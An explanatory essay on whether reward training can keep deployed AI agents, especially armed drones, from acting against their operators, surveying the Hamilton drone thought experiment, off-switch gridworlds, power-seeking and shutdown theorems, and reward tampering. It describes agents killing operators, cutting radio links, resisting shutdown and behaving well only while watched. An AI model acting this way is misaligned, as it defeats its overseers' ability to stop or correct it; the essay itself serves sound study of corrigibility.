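# Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Guarantee That Deployed Agents Stay Neutral Toward Their Creators?

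## What the question asks: reward, neutrality and guarantee

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by acting, receiving a numerical reward for the result, and adjusting itself to earn higher rewards. Deep reinforcement learning does this with a neural network of many layers. Engineers have used it to build programs that play Go and StarCraft, to control robots, and to train language models in the later stages of development. The creators who design and train such a program, and the operators who direct it in use and can overrule or stop it, have an interest in knowing that it will not turn against them. Whether training by reward can guarantee this is disputed. Armed military systems are the hardest case because they can use force, face adversaries who want them to fail, and may lose contact with the people in command.

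In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites. A human operator gave the final go or no-go. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A "Thought Experiment"* (2023) quotes the society's report of the talk at length. According to that report, the drone earned points by destroying sites, so it missed out on points when the operator refused a strike. "It killed the operator because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective," Hamilton said. He said the team then taught the drone that it would lose points for killing the operator, and it instead destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

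None of this happened. Newspapers at first reported it as a real exercise, and The Irish Times, carrying a Guardian story, described a virtual test staged by the US military. On 2 June the society added a correction in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke". According to the correction, the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military, and the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, real or simulated. The fact-checkers at Full Fact, in *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023), got the same denial from an Air Force spokesperson but could not establish where the thought experiment came from.

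Hamilton still stood by the substance of the story, saying that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that this was a "plausible outcome". But Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that he did not think it could have happened the way Hamilton described it (*What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled drone*, 2023). Which of them is right depends on details that the story leaves out.

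### How reward trains an agent

In reinforcement learning, the drone's control software is called the agent, and everything it deals with is the environment, including the airspace, the missile sites, the radio and the operator. The standard set-up does not mark the operator as a different sort of thing from a missile site. At each step the agent takes in an observation and picks an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Here it is a neural network, and its parameters, a large set of adjustable numbers, determine what it does.

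Training tries to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. A value below 1 makes early rewards count for more. With $\gamma = 0.99$, in Murphy's example, a reward of 1 that takes 15 steps to reach counts as 0.86 and one that takes 17 steps counts as 0.84, so the quicker route wins by a little. At $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward matters. A run from a starting state to an end state is an episode, which for the drone would be one simulated sortie, and the aim of training is the policy with the highest expected return over many of them.

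*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes an agent that begins without knowing which actions earn reward and has to explore to find out. The training algorithm then adjusts the agent's parameters so that, roughly, actions that led to a high return become more likely. This repeats for thousands or millions of episodes. Designers never have to explain how to do the task, which is the method's main attraction. This freedom also means that the algorithm will strengthen any sequence of actions that raises the return, including ones the designers hadn't thought of.

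The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the usual definition, in which the reward signal defines the agent's goal. This is true by definition of the mathematical problem, but it does not determine what the trained network will pursue in situations that were absent from training. A network can earn the maximum reward in training while having learned a different goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

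### The arithmetic of a veto

Suppose Hamilton's drone has ten missile sites to destroy, each worth 10 points, and the operator vetoes strikes on four of them. Without discounting, a drone that obeys destroys six sites and earns 60 points, while one that first disables the operator destroys all ten and earns 100. If training works as intended, in the sense of finding the policy with the highest return, it will produce the second drone.

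The designers now add a penalty of 50 for harming the operator. Disabling the operator earns 100 minus the penalty, so any penalty above 40 makes obedience the better choice.

| What the drone does | Sites destroyed | Return with no penalty | Return with a 50-point penalty for harming the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the vetoes | 6 | 60 | 60 |
| Disables the operator | 10 | 100 | 50 |
| Cuts the radio link | 10 | 100 | 100 |

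The penalty does exactly what its designers asked. It removes one route, and the drone that cuts the link still earns 100 because no one wrote a penalty for that. They could add one. But the 40-point gap comes from the vetoes themselves, and it stays on offer to any route that escapes them without touching a penalised act: jamming its own receiver, say, or flying behind a ridge where the signal does not reach. This is a specification failure, meaning that behaviour the designers did not want can raise the reward as they wrote it. (A different repair is to pay the drone for each site it spares on command, which attacks the gap directly.)

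The agent can still gain by cutting the link even if doing so requires a detour. Suppose that all the points arrive together at the end and that $\gamma = 0.99$ per step. Each step of delay then reduces the disobedient 100 by 1%, so it takes 51 extra steps to fall below 60. The risk of failure matters more. If a failed attempt on the link ends the sortie with no points at all, the attempt is worthwhile only when it succeeds more than 60% of the time. If failure merely leaves the vetoes in force, any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile.

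The drone's calculation includes no hostility toward the operator. Paul Scharre, a former Army reconnaissance team leader who has written several books on military AI, similarly told DefenseScoop that reinforcement learning agents do surprising things, but rarely because they understand their situation and turn on a controller. Usually they have followed directions literally or found a way to exploit the reward. His favourite case is a Tetris program that learned to pause the game just before the last brick fell to avoid losing.

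### What has to be true for the drone to learn this

Hamilton's account has a gap. If the drone needs a "go" before it can fire, killing the operator earns it no further points, because a dead operator can't give one. The attack raises the drone's score only if the system treats silence as consent, or if the drone can fire without permission and the scoring program awards the points anyway. The War Zone touched on this problem when it asked whether the system could rewrite its own parameters in flight, since a rule requiring human input before any strike should otherwise have held. The ordinary engineering choice of what the drone does when it loses radio contact therefore matters a lot, arguably more than the drone's intelligence.

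The simulator must also represent the operator as an object with a position, let the drone's weapons destroy that object, and stop the vetoes when they do. A simulator for hunting missile sites needs none of these features, but researchers who study the problem include them on purpose. In *Enter the Matrix* (2017), an agent on a small grid earned 10 points for each step in a task cell and lost 1 for each step anywhere else. A simulated human walked a circuit and occasionally touched a red button, which took control of the agent and steered it away from the task. Besides moving and doing its task, the agent could take a "disable" action, which the designers had included and which permanently disabled the button if used in the right cell. Training ran for 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps each, so the agent had ten million steps in which to discover this by chance.

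Random exploration can take a long time to find a particular sequence of actions. Suppose that cutting the link requires five specific actions in a row and that the drone has ten to choose from at each step. Choosing at random, it will hit the sequence once in 100,000 attempts on average. With one attempt per episode, it has about a 10% chance of finding the sequence in 10,000 episodes and is nearly certain to find it in a million. An agent can therefore look safe after short training only because it has not yet found the sequence.

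Even when the route is easy to find, whether the agent takes it can depend on its learning algorithm as well as the reward. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, includes one in which the agent must cross a cell that half the time stops it and holds it there, losing a point a step, until the episode ends. The agent can earn the highest reward by first stepping on a button that disables the interruption. The designers wanted an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruptions. Q-learning meets that standard because it does not count interruptions as part of its own policy; it values each action as if the agent will be free to make the best choice afterwards. Algorithms that learn from what actually follows their actions do count interruptions, so they have an incentive to press the button. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) reports matching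 results for Q-learning on a similar off-switch task.

This applies most strictly to an agent trained from scratch that knows only its simulator. A policy built on a language model has already learned from a good deal of text about operators and radio towers, so it need not discover the idea of attacking them by chance. For the drone Hamilton described, Shanahan's conclusion holds if the drone cannot fire without a "go", or if its simulated world contains only missile sites. Hamilton's conclusion holds if the simulator lets the drone attack its operator or the tower, the drone earns points for unauthorised kills, and training lasts long enough.

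### What "neutral" has to mean

Military writers have also discussed the worry on a much larger scale. In *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, an article from the Marine Corps University Press, Zweibelson (2023) considers a "singleton", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for a single decision-maker at the top of human civilisation. In his worst case, an AI of that kind decides to move against its human creators, perhaps in half a century, perhaps in several centuries. He calls the article a thought piece, and it offers no evidence about trained agents. Eddins is more dismissive in *At Altitude*, published in the Air Force's own magazine. Introducing an interview with Hamilton, he lists machines that violently express their angst against their creators among the preconceptions people pick up from the media. Both writers are describing machines with a grievance or a will of their own. The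 drone in the arithmetic has neither and still attacks its operator, so a useful definition of neutrality should not depend on motives.

An agent's conduct is neutral if it does not act to harm, deceive, obstruct or escape its creators and operators, whatever its inner goals. This is slightly weaker than what AI safety researchers call corrigibility. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes the requirements that Nate Soares and colleagues set out in 2015: a corrigible agent tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. Some of these require active help, which neutrality does not. An agent that noticed a broken shutdown button and left it broken would fail the repair requirement, but its conduct would still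 be neutral.

Confusing indifference with neutral conduct is probably the most common mistake in this area. An indifferent agent has goals that give no weight to what happens to people. The drone in the no-penalty column is indifferent to its operator, so it disables the operator when doing so lets it earn 40 points. Caring about people does not guarantee neutral conduct either, since an agent that cared very much about its operator might deceive the operator for what it believed was the operator's own good.

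Neutrality also has a technical sense, Neutrality about length, which this text writes with a capital N. It comes from Elliott Thornley's work on agents that do not resist shutdown. Shutdown makes a run shorter, so Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley et al. proposed a way to measure this and a reward function that penalises an agent for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length, so that it learns to choose between lengths at random while still pursuing its goal well within each length. Simple agents in gridworlds learned to do both. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) have since applied the method to deep reinforcement learning agents and language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. According to a forum post with the same title as the first paper, such an agent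 will not spend resources on shifting the odds between a longer run and a shorter one, which would "plausibly" keep it shutdownable.

Neutrality about length is a narrower property than neutral conduct, which is what the people who field an armed agent need. Suppose every sortie lasts 200 steps. Cutting the radio link to stop the vetoes doesn't change that, so a drone could be perfectly Neutral about length and still cut the link for the same 40 points as before. It could also deceive its operator about what it had hit without adding or losing a step. If Neutrality works as its designers hope, it removes one large reason for conflict with operators, a preference for running longer, but not the others.

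### What would count as a guarantee

Guarantees of neutrality can vary greatly in strength and in what they cover. A guarantee could cover a training method, meaning that every agent trained that way is neutral, or only one trained network that someone has examined. A guarantee about the method would be much more useful, but is much harder to support.

The strongest guarantee is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system satisfies a precisely stated property for every input in a stated set. For the drone, the property might be that the network never outputs the command to release a weapon while the veto signal is on, for all sensor readings within given ranges. Such a proof rules out any violation of the property for those inputs, but a system can satisfy the property and still act against its operator. The drone that destroys the tower satisfies it, because no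 veto signal comes in once the tower is down. "Does not act against its operator" is a statement about the world, so someone has to translate it into the network's inputs and outputs before it can be proved.

A weaker guarantee would bound the probability that the drone acts against its operator on any one sortie, for example at below 1 in 1,000. Testing can support such a bound. If 3,000 independent sorties pass without an incident, we can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. But even at a rate of 1 in 1,000, a fleet that flies 1,000 sorties has a 63% chance of at least one incident. The bound is also meaningful only if the test sorties resemble the real ones. Researchers call a difference between the two distribution shift, and an adversary will try to cause it.

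The next level down is a record of passed tests, with no claim about how the tests relate to use. Emelia Probasco, a former Navy surface warfare officer at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that her first reaction to Hamilton's story was that this is why the military runs tests, including in simulation. She is right that a simulated sortie is the place to catch such a drone. But a drone that had learned to cut the link when the operator vetoed a target would pass every test in which the operator approved all the targets, so testers have to think of including a veto.

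An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It can include proofs, bounds and test records. It comes last in this ranking because it is only as certain as its weakest step, and some steps usually rest on human judgement. But it can cover the whole arrangement, including the radio, the crew and the lock on the weapon, which is a large advantage over a proof that covers only the network. An operator might reasonably prefer a good assurance case to a proof of the wrong property.

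The War Zone asked why the drone in the story would merely lose points for attacking friendly forces, when its designers could have blocked such attacks altogether with geofencing (software that forbids certain actions in certain places) or some other means. Runtime assurance, a separate and simpler mechanism that checks an agent's actions and blocks the unsafe ones, may well give a stronger guarantee than any reward. But that guarantee would come from the separate mechanism, and it would hold even if training had gone badly. This is a reason to distinguish what deep reinforcement learning can guarantee from what a well-engineered system containing a trained agent can guarantee.

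Each of these promises also depends on whether the agent still learns after deployment. In Murphy's general scheme, a learning algorithm may keep updating the policy's parameters, on a slower timescale than the agent acts. If the creators switch that algorithm off, the policy is frozen, and the deployed drone runs the same network they tested. In the field, either no program scores the drone or nothing learns from the scores, so its behavior reflects what earned points in training. That behavior can still vary, because the agent in Murphy's account also keeps an internal state, a running summary of what it has observed. The same network can therefore respond differently to the same radio message an hour later.

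If the learning algorithm keeps running after deployment, the agent's parameters keep changing. The drone could then discover how to use a radio tower on its fortieth sortie, even if it showed no sign of this in testing. A proof about last month's parameters doesn't apply to this month's unless it also covers the updates. A guarantee for an agent that keeps learning therefore has to cover the learning process, including rewards and experiences that the creators no longer control. Most of what anyone can hope to verify concerns frozen policies, whose parameters no longer change.

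### Where opinion divides

Some argue that reward cannot guarantee neutrality, because training shapes behaviour only in the situations it includes and only through the reward that someone managed to specify, while escaping correction would help an agent achieve many of the goals it might end up with. Others hold that training does not produce opposition to operators by default, and that the usefulness of escaping correction for some goals does not show that an agent will try it. Thorstad partly supports them by arguing that the step from "useful for many goals" to "likely to resist shutdown" needs further assumptions about what an agent's goals are and how it weighs them. But he addresses only resistance in situations where the agent's acts would lead to an existential catastrophe, and he does not expect even sceptics to dispute that some leading systems already resist shutdown in some situations.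 Thornley and his co-authors consider resistance to shutdown a serious danger, but they think training with a suitable reward can produce an agent that does not care whether its operators switch it off.

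## The view that reward cannot guarantee neutrality

People who hold this view don't need to claim that trained agents come to resent their creators. Their argument has four steps:

1. Reward selects behaviour, not goals. The training algorithm responds to the return that follows an action and never inspects why the network chose it.
2. Many goals fit the same training record. If two goals call for the same action in every situation that came up in training, they earn the same reward, so the reward cannot favour one over the other.
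3. An agent can achieve most of these goals more fully if it stays active and nobody obstructs it.
4. An agent with no ill will may therefore oppose its operators when they try to stop or redirect it in a situation that training did not cover.

Steps 1 and 2 are nearly enough for a weak conclusion, that reward alone cannot guarantee neutral conduct. If ten goals fit the record and one of them would lead the agent to cut its radio link, the creators can't rule that one out from the record. The strong conclusion, that the agent will probably act against its operators, also requires that most of the ten goals favour resistance and that training is reasonably likely to produce one of those. Much of the formal work tries to support these two additional premises.

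### Why so many goals favour staying active

Step 3 goes back to the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, who argued for it in 2008, and to Bostrom, who gave it its usual form in 2012. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, quote Bostrom's argument that certain things raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so a broad range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. In Atari games, for example, avoiding death helps both a player trying to finish the game and one exploring out of curiosity. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, credits the same two writers and adds the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

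An instrumental incentive is a reason to do something because it helps achieve a goal. Suppose one drone has learned to photograph every bridge in a valley and another has learned to keep a convoy in view. The goals have nothing in common, but an operator can stop either drone from achieving its goal by grounding it, cutting its fuel, or giving it a different goal. Each drone therefore has an instrumental incentive to prevent these actions, even if it doesn't value its own survival.

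An agent's incentive to avoid shutdown disappears once it finishes its task, and never arises if shutdown serves its goal. Other goals can also outweigh this incentive, which is one of Thorstad's objections.

### Counting the rewards that favour shutdown

Bostrom did not say how wide his "wide range" of goals is, but Turner and colleagues found a way to measure it. They started from a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads to each next state, and a reward. They removed the reward and asked which actions would be best under each possible replacement.

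Suppose a drone can choose among four lasting states: shut down, patrolling the coast, circling the airfield or following a convoy. It stays in the state it picks and collects that state's reward at every step. If the four rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, say uniformly between 0 and 1, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. The best policy goes to that state, so shutdown is optimal one time in four. With 100 lasting states, it would be optimal one time in 100, even though its reward is drawn in the same way as the others.

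The same count works without random draws. There are 24 ways to assign any four different rewards, such as 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, to the four states. Six of these put the highest reward on shutdown, and 18 put it on another state. When Turner and colleagues say that something holds for "most" reward functions, they mean most of the versions produced by taking one reward function and shuffling which states get which rewards.

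Their general theorem covers agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited run, which corresponds to a discount factor of 1. If such an agent could end up in shutdown or in several other states where it can remain, then for most reward functions the optimal policy never enters shutdown, because the agent could not leave it as it could when passing through other states. In Pac-Man, for example, if a ghost waits to the left, going left ends the game, while going right keeps thousands of possible futures open. Going right is best under most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's own score.

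Turner and colleagues also give a definition of power. An agent's power in a state is how well it could do from there, averaged over possible reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the best return available from state $s$ under reward function $R$, and $R(s)$ is the reward for being in $s$ at the start, which the agent cannot affect. The factor in front puts the result on the scale of a single reward. A drone that has shut down has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw between 0 and 1. A drone that has refused shutdown and can still go straight to any of the other three states has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. An action that leads to more power is not always the better choice. In one of the paper's examples, the action that leads to a power of 3/4 is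 better than the action that leads to 2/3 for only a third of reward functions, because for the rest it is a detour.

They extrapolate boldly from these results, writing that agents that maximise average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". But the theorem applies to optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, and they caution that learned policies are rarely optimal. They also admit that designers don't choose rewards by shuffling them. A designer who wants the drone to shut down will aim for one of the six arrangements, although Turner and colleagues think this may be hard. An operator most needs to know when an agent that seeks power will take it away from others, and the researchers don't claim to understand this formally.

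The count also depends on how someone describes the environment. If the model has three separate shutdown states (parked in a hangar, landed in a field, ditched at sea) and only one state in which the drone carries on, then by the same arithmetic some form of shutdown is optimal three times in four. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises the related objection that facts about most rearrangements of an agent's values are little help in predicting what that agent will do.

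### From optimal policies to trained agents

Creators choose rewards and situations to produce the behaviour they want, rather than at random, so any result about trained agents must account for what training rules out. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, do this by defining a training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was the best possible. They assume that an agent learns a goal, which they treat as a reward function that may differ from the one its creators wrote.

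They then put the agent in a new situation, where one action shuts it down and the others do not. Neither the shutdown state nor any other state it can reach from there appeared in training. In their model, shutdown pays its reward once, while a state that the agent can keep returning to pays repeatedly. (Turner and colleagues let the shutdown state go on paying forever, which is more favourable to shutdown.)

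The proof swaps rewards. Suppose a drone has learned a goal that gives a reward of 5 for shutting down and 0.02 per step for circling the airfield. At $\gamma = 0.99$, circling forever is worth 0.02 × 100 = 2, so the drone shuts down if it has no better option. If the two rewards are swapped, circling is worth 5 × 100 = 500 and shutting down is worth 0.02, so the drone keeps flying. The swapped goal fits the training record exactly as well as the original, because neither state came up in training.

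If there are $n$ states like the airfield, each goal that favours shutdown has $n$ counterparts that avoid it. No two goals that favour shutdown share a counterpart, so at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals avoid shutdown. This is three-quarters when $n = 3$ and 99% when $n = 99$. A state where the agent can remain counts towards $n$ if staying there is worth more than receiving the same reward once, immediately. At $\gamma = 0.99$ this includes states up to about 460 steps away, and at $\gamma = 0.9$ only those within about 22 steps. An agent that discounts the future heavily therefore has fewer reasons to keep running.

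Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal at all.
- Training picks this goal at random from the compatible set.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- Rewards are never negative.
- The discount factor is high.
- No state from training is reachable from the new situation.

Some of these assumptions are easy to break. A drone that loses a point for every step in the air may prefer to shut down. If a drone's creators rehearsed that shutdown in training, the theorem does not apply, because shutdown is no longer a new state. The random pick is the hardest assumption to defend, because there is little reason to expect that training a neural network treats all compatible goals alike. Krakovna and Kramar call for work on how likely their assumptions are to hold. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats it as an open empirical question whether trained frontier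 systems represent shutdown as a cost, and notes that Turner himself has argued that trained policies do not optimise reward.

The weak conclusion doesn't depend on the assumption that training picks a goal at random. In the setting that Krakovna and Kramar describe, if a goal that accepts shutdown fits the training record, so does one that avoids shutdown. The record therefore can't rule out a goal that avoids shutdown, however unlikely training is to produce it.

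### Thornley's shutdown theorem

Thornley instead starts with an agent that has finished training, without specifying which reward produced it, and works out how its preferences would lead it to treat a shutdown button. Here, an agent need only act as if it prefers something to count as preferring it.

The agent has three options. It can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to cause someone to press it. These actions change the chance of a press and nothing else. His first theorem has six premises, which in plain words are:

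- The agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead, predicting what it would do next and choosing with that in mind.
- It does not care in itself whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens as a result.
- If it is indifferent between two outcomes, it does not mind probability moving from one to the other.
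- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- If it prefers one outcome to another, it prefers a higher chance of the better one.

An agent that meets all six conditions and prefers to keep running will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing the shutdown button. Suppose the operator will press it with a probability of 50% if the agent does nothing and 10% if the agent interferes. Interfering raises the agent's chance of continuing to run from 50% to 90%, and by assumption the agent loses nothing by doing so. The theorem also implies that an agent that prefers shutdown will try to get someone to press the button.

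An agent that did not care whether it kept running would escape this result, so Thornley asks whether a useful agent could be like that. He imagines an agent whose job is to discover facts. It may have a short run or a long one, find between zero and five facts in either, and prefer more facts to fewer when the length is the same. That makes 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. Assume also that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes, so that it lacks a preference only when the two tie exactly. A short run with three facts can then tie with at most one long run, because the agent ranks all the long runs against each other. At most 6 of the 36 pairs can tie, which leaves at least 30 in which the agent cares how long it runs. (Thornley's own later proposal, Neutrality about length, starts by giving up the assumption that the agent can rank every pair.)

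Making an agent sacrifice something to interfere with the shutdown button does not reliably deter it. Under Thornley's third theorem, the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to control the button, and most useful work requires patience. In his example, a useful agent should prefer finding 101 facts at the second step to finding 50 at the first. This agent will also give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding the 101.

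The obvious way to make the third premise false is to penalise the agent in training whenever it tampers with the button. Thornley doubts this would give much assurance. The agent could still mislead its operators, build a decoy button or get another agent to interfere. If the creators trained against each method separately, they could not tell whether the agent had learned a general aversion or a list of specific ones. The aversion might also be too weak, lasting throughout training but giving way when the agent gets a chance to achieve its goal on a much larger scale. The designers of Hamilton's drone had the same trouble with the radio tower, except that here the creators may not find out in time. Thorstad notes that some natural replies to Thornley deny the third premise.

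The theorem shows how a preference for running leads to interference, given the other premises, but it cannot show that deep reinforcement learning produces agents that have this preference or meet those premises. Many existing programs clearly don't. Thornley's example is MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which does not represent the possibility of people switching it off and has no way to stop them.

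### Interfering with the supply of reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent might turn against its creators even if they wrote the right reward, because the reward still has to reach the agent through some physical process that the agent can interfere with.

Their article for The Conversation explains the argument with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera shows this number to an agent, which acts to make it as high as possible. The agent's past rewards are equally consistent with being rewarded for the number on the box and for the number the camera sees. The agent can test this by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. When it does, its reward matches the paper, so it then has reason to control what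 the camera sees and ignore the state of the world.

The agent risks little by running the experiment compared with what it might gain. Suppose the box usually shows 0.7, the agent gives each explanation a 50% chance, and it expects to run for another 1,000 steps. If reward depends on what the camera sees, showing it a card with a 1 on it adds 0.3 per step, or 300 in total. The expected gain is about 150, while the test risks at most one step's reward.

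For the agent to reach this point, four things have to be true. It must understand the sources of its reward well enough to think of both explanations. It must be rational enough to test them when the answer is worth having. It must lack a strong built-in conviction that the box is what matters. And the test must not put much reward at risk. Cohen and his co-authors argue that such an agent would use all available energy to protect its camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and "meddling humans", leaving people nothing to live on. This further assumes that an agent can gain that much power and that sufficiently advanced agents would beat humans in a direct contest. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* attaches the same two assumptions to the conclusion.

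This argument applies most directly to an agent that still receives reward after deployment and plans how to get more. A drone with a frozen policy and no scoring program on board has no supply of reward to capture, but a drone that keeps learning in the field does. If its reward comes from an operator's ratings, the operator is part of that supply. Cohen and his co-authors discuss several ways to avoid the problem, including agents that plan only a short way ahead and agents that imitate people, but they have concerns about each. They also warn that militaries should not expect to turn such agents into weapons, or expect their adversaries to do so, because weapons must be "destructive and directable, not just destructive".

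### Why indifference is not safety

Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, criticizes a plan by David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers. They expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience, with rewards based on measurements such as exam results or heart rate and adjusted to the user's feedback. Byrnes thinks a powerful agent of this kind would, by default, show "callous indifference" to whether people, including its programmers and users, live or die.

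His main reason is that learning about people does not make an agent care about them. Someone who watches a man queue for ice cream learns what the queue leads to, but this is a reason to join only if the watcher already wants ice cream. Similarly, an agent can learn exactly what its operator wants without wanting to provide it. A drone that perfectly predicts its operator's vetoes can use the predictions to comply with the vetoes or to move out of radio range before they are sent.

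Byrnes argues that people rarely treat each other this way because nearly all of us have innate social drives that make kindness and following norms rewarding in themselves. An agent would need a reward function that did the same, and he says nobody knows how to write one. Without it, the agent cooperates when doing so benefits it. If that is 95% of the time, Byrnes sees no reason to expect it to cooperate in the other 5%. A drone that makes 20 relevant decisions per sortie would then fail to cooperate once per sortie on average.

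Engineers today train an agent, watch what it does, switch it off if they dislike the result, change the reward and try again. Byrnes calls this a great approach for now, but it stops working when an agent can plan well enough to treat the engineers' intervention as an obstacle to avoid, for example by behaving well while they watch. Until then, an indifferent agent may be quite safe, as MuZero is, but only because its abilities are limited. If its creators later give it a better model of the world or more ways to act, they remove that protection without changing its goals.

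Byrnes makes an exception for current language models. They learn most of their behaviour by predicting human text, so when a model seems kind, he takes this as some evidence that it is. He adds that developers are using more reinforcement learning on top of this training, and that callous behaviour is growing along with it, from a low level. The exception therefore applies more to a drone controller built on a language model than to one trained from scratch, and it applies less the more the creators rely on reward to make the controller good at fighting. Byrnes is more confident about future agents than his evidence justifies, since nobody has yet built the agents he describes.

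### What the strong conclusion still needs

These arguments might support the strong conclusion that a trained agent will probably oppose its operators as a means to something else. For this to happen, the agent must have learned something like a goal, resistance must serve that goal, the agent must know that its operators can stop it, it must have a way to prevent this, and the benefits of doing so must outweigh the drawbacks. If each of these conditions is 80% likely, given the ones before it, the chance of all five is only about 33%, so the conclusion is more likely false than true even though each step is plausible.

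An armed drone with a 33% chance of opposing its operators would still be unusable. Its creators need a good reason to believe that the chance is close to zero, and a record of high returns is not one. Thornley argues that they can be no more confident that an agent will leave its shutdown button alone than they are that it violates at least one of his theorems' conditions. If they are 90% sure that it violates one, they can be at most 90% sure that it won't interfere with the button.

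## The view that trained agents do not oppose their operators by default

Sceptics can accept that a record of high reward cannot guarantee neutral conduct and still reject the stronger conclusion that trained agents oppose their operators by default. They think nobody has shown that most of the goals an agent might learn favour resisting its operators, or that training tends to produce such a goal. On this view, creators should expect opposition only when something specific causes it. That would lower their estimate of the danger, but it would not guarantee neutrality.

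### A useful means can cost too much

Thorstad, a philosopher, points out that an agent may have many goals, and that staying active may serve one of them and damage the others. So even if self-preservation helps with each of many goals taken singly, it doesn't follow that it helps with all of an agent's goals taken together. His companion paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes the same point about money. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

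Hamilton's drone would gain 40 points by escaping the vetoes, 10 for each of the four vetoed sites. If it has also learned to care what its operator wants, and counts each strike against the operator's wishes as a loss of more than 10 points, it will obey the vetoes. This goal works better than the 50-point penalty for harming the operator because it also makes cutting the radio link pointless, since the drone would still know that the operator didn't want those sites destroyed.

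One objection is that a drone trained from scratch could get such a goal only from reward. While the radio works, "do what the operator wants" and "hold fire when a veto arrives" lead to the same actions and earn the same points. But a drone that learned the second goal will treat a dead radio as permission to fire. The drone must also give enough weight to what the operator wants, since a concern that outweighs a 10-point site may not outweigh a 500-point one.

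Thorstad can answer that the agents people worry about most are not trained from scratch. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone alive with tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that the model understands what people would object to, but much weaker evidence about what an agent would do with real tools and a task to finish. Byrnes's distinction between knowing what people want and wanting to provide it applies here.

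Much of the sceptical case concerns how far an agent would go to gain power. Many people pursue money, far fewer would rob a bank for it, and almost nobody seeks permanent control over humanity. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* argues that the case for existential risk needs agents that would seek such control, while the usual reasoning supports only agents that seek power in the way most people pursue money. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to a similar point about nation-states, which seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

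This is a good argument against inferring extinction from the usefulness of power, but it should do little to reassure a military operator. An armed drone with no goal beyond its current sortie could still cut the link to its operator once to destroy a site the operator had vetoed, and that would be unacceptable to the operator.

### Whether goals in general favour power

Other sceptics grant that an agent has a single coherent set of goals but question whether those goals would usually favour survival and power. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow supposes that an agent's desires are picked at random and uses decision theory to work out what it would tend to choose. He finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that leave more options open later. According to Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*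 (2025), Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but does not count power-seeking among them.

These biases can favour opposite actions. A drone biased against leaving things to chance might disable an unpredictable operator, or it might avoid an attack on the radio tower that could fail. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow said he had "no idea" which bias would win in a particular decision. He also thought critics could object to how he spreads probability over possible desires. The objection that weakened the power-seeking theorems applies to his argument too, because creators don't draw an agent's desires at random. The bias towards keeping choices open also gives some support to the opposing view, since shutdown closes nearly all of them.

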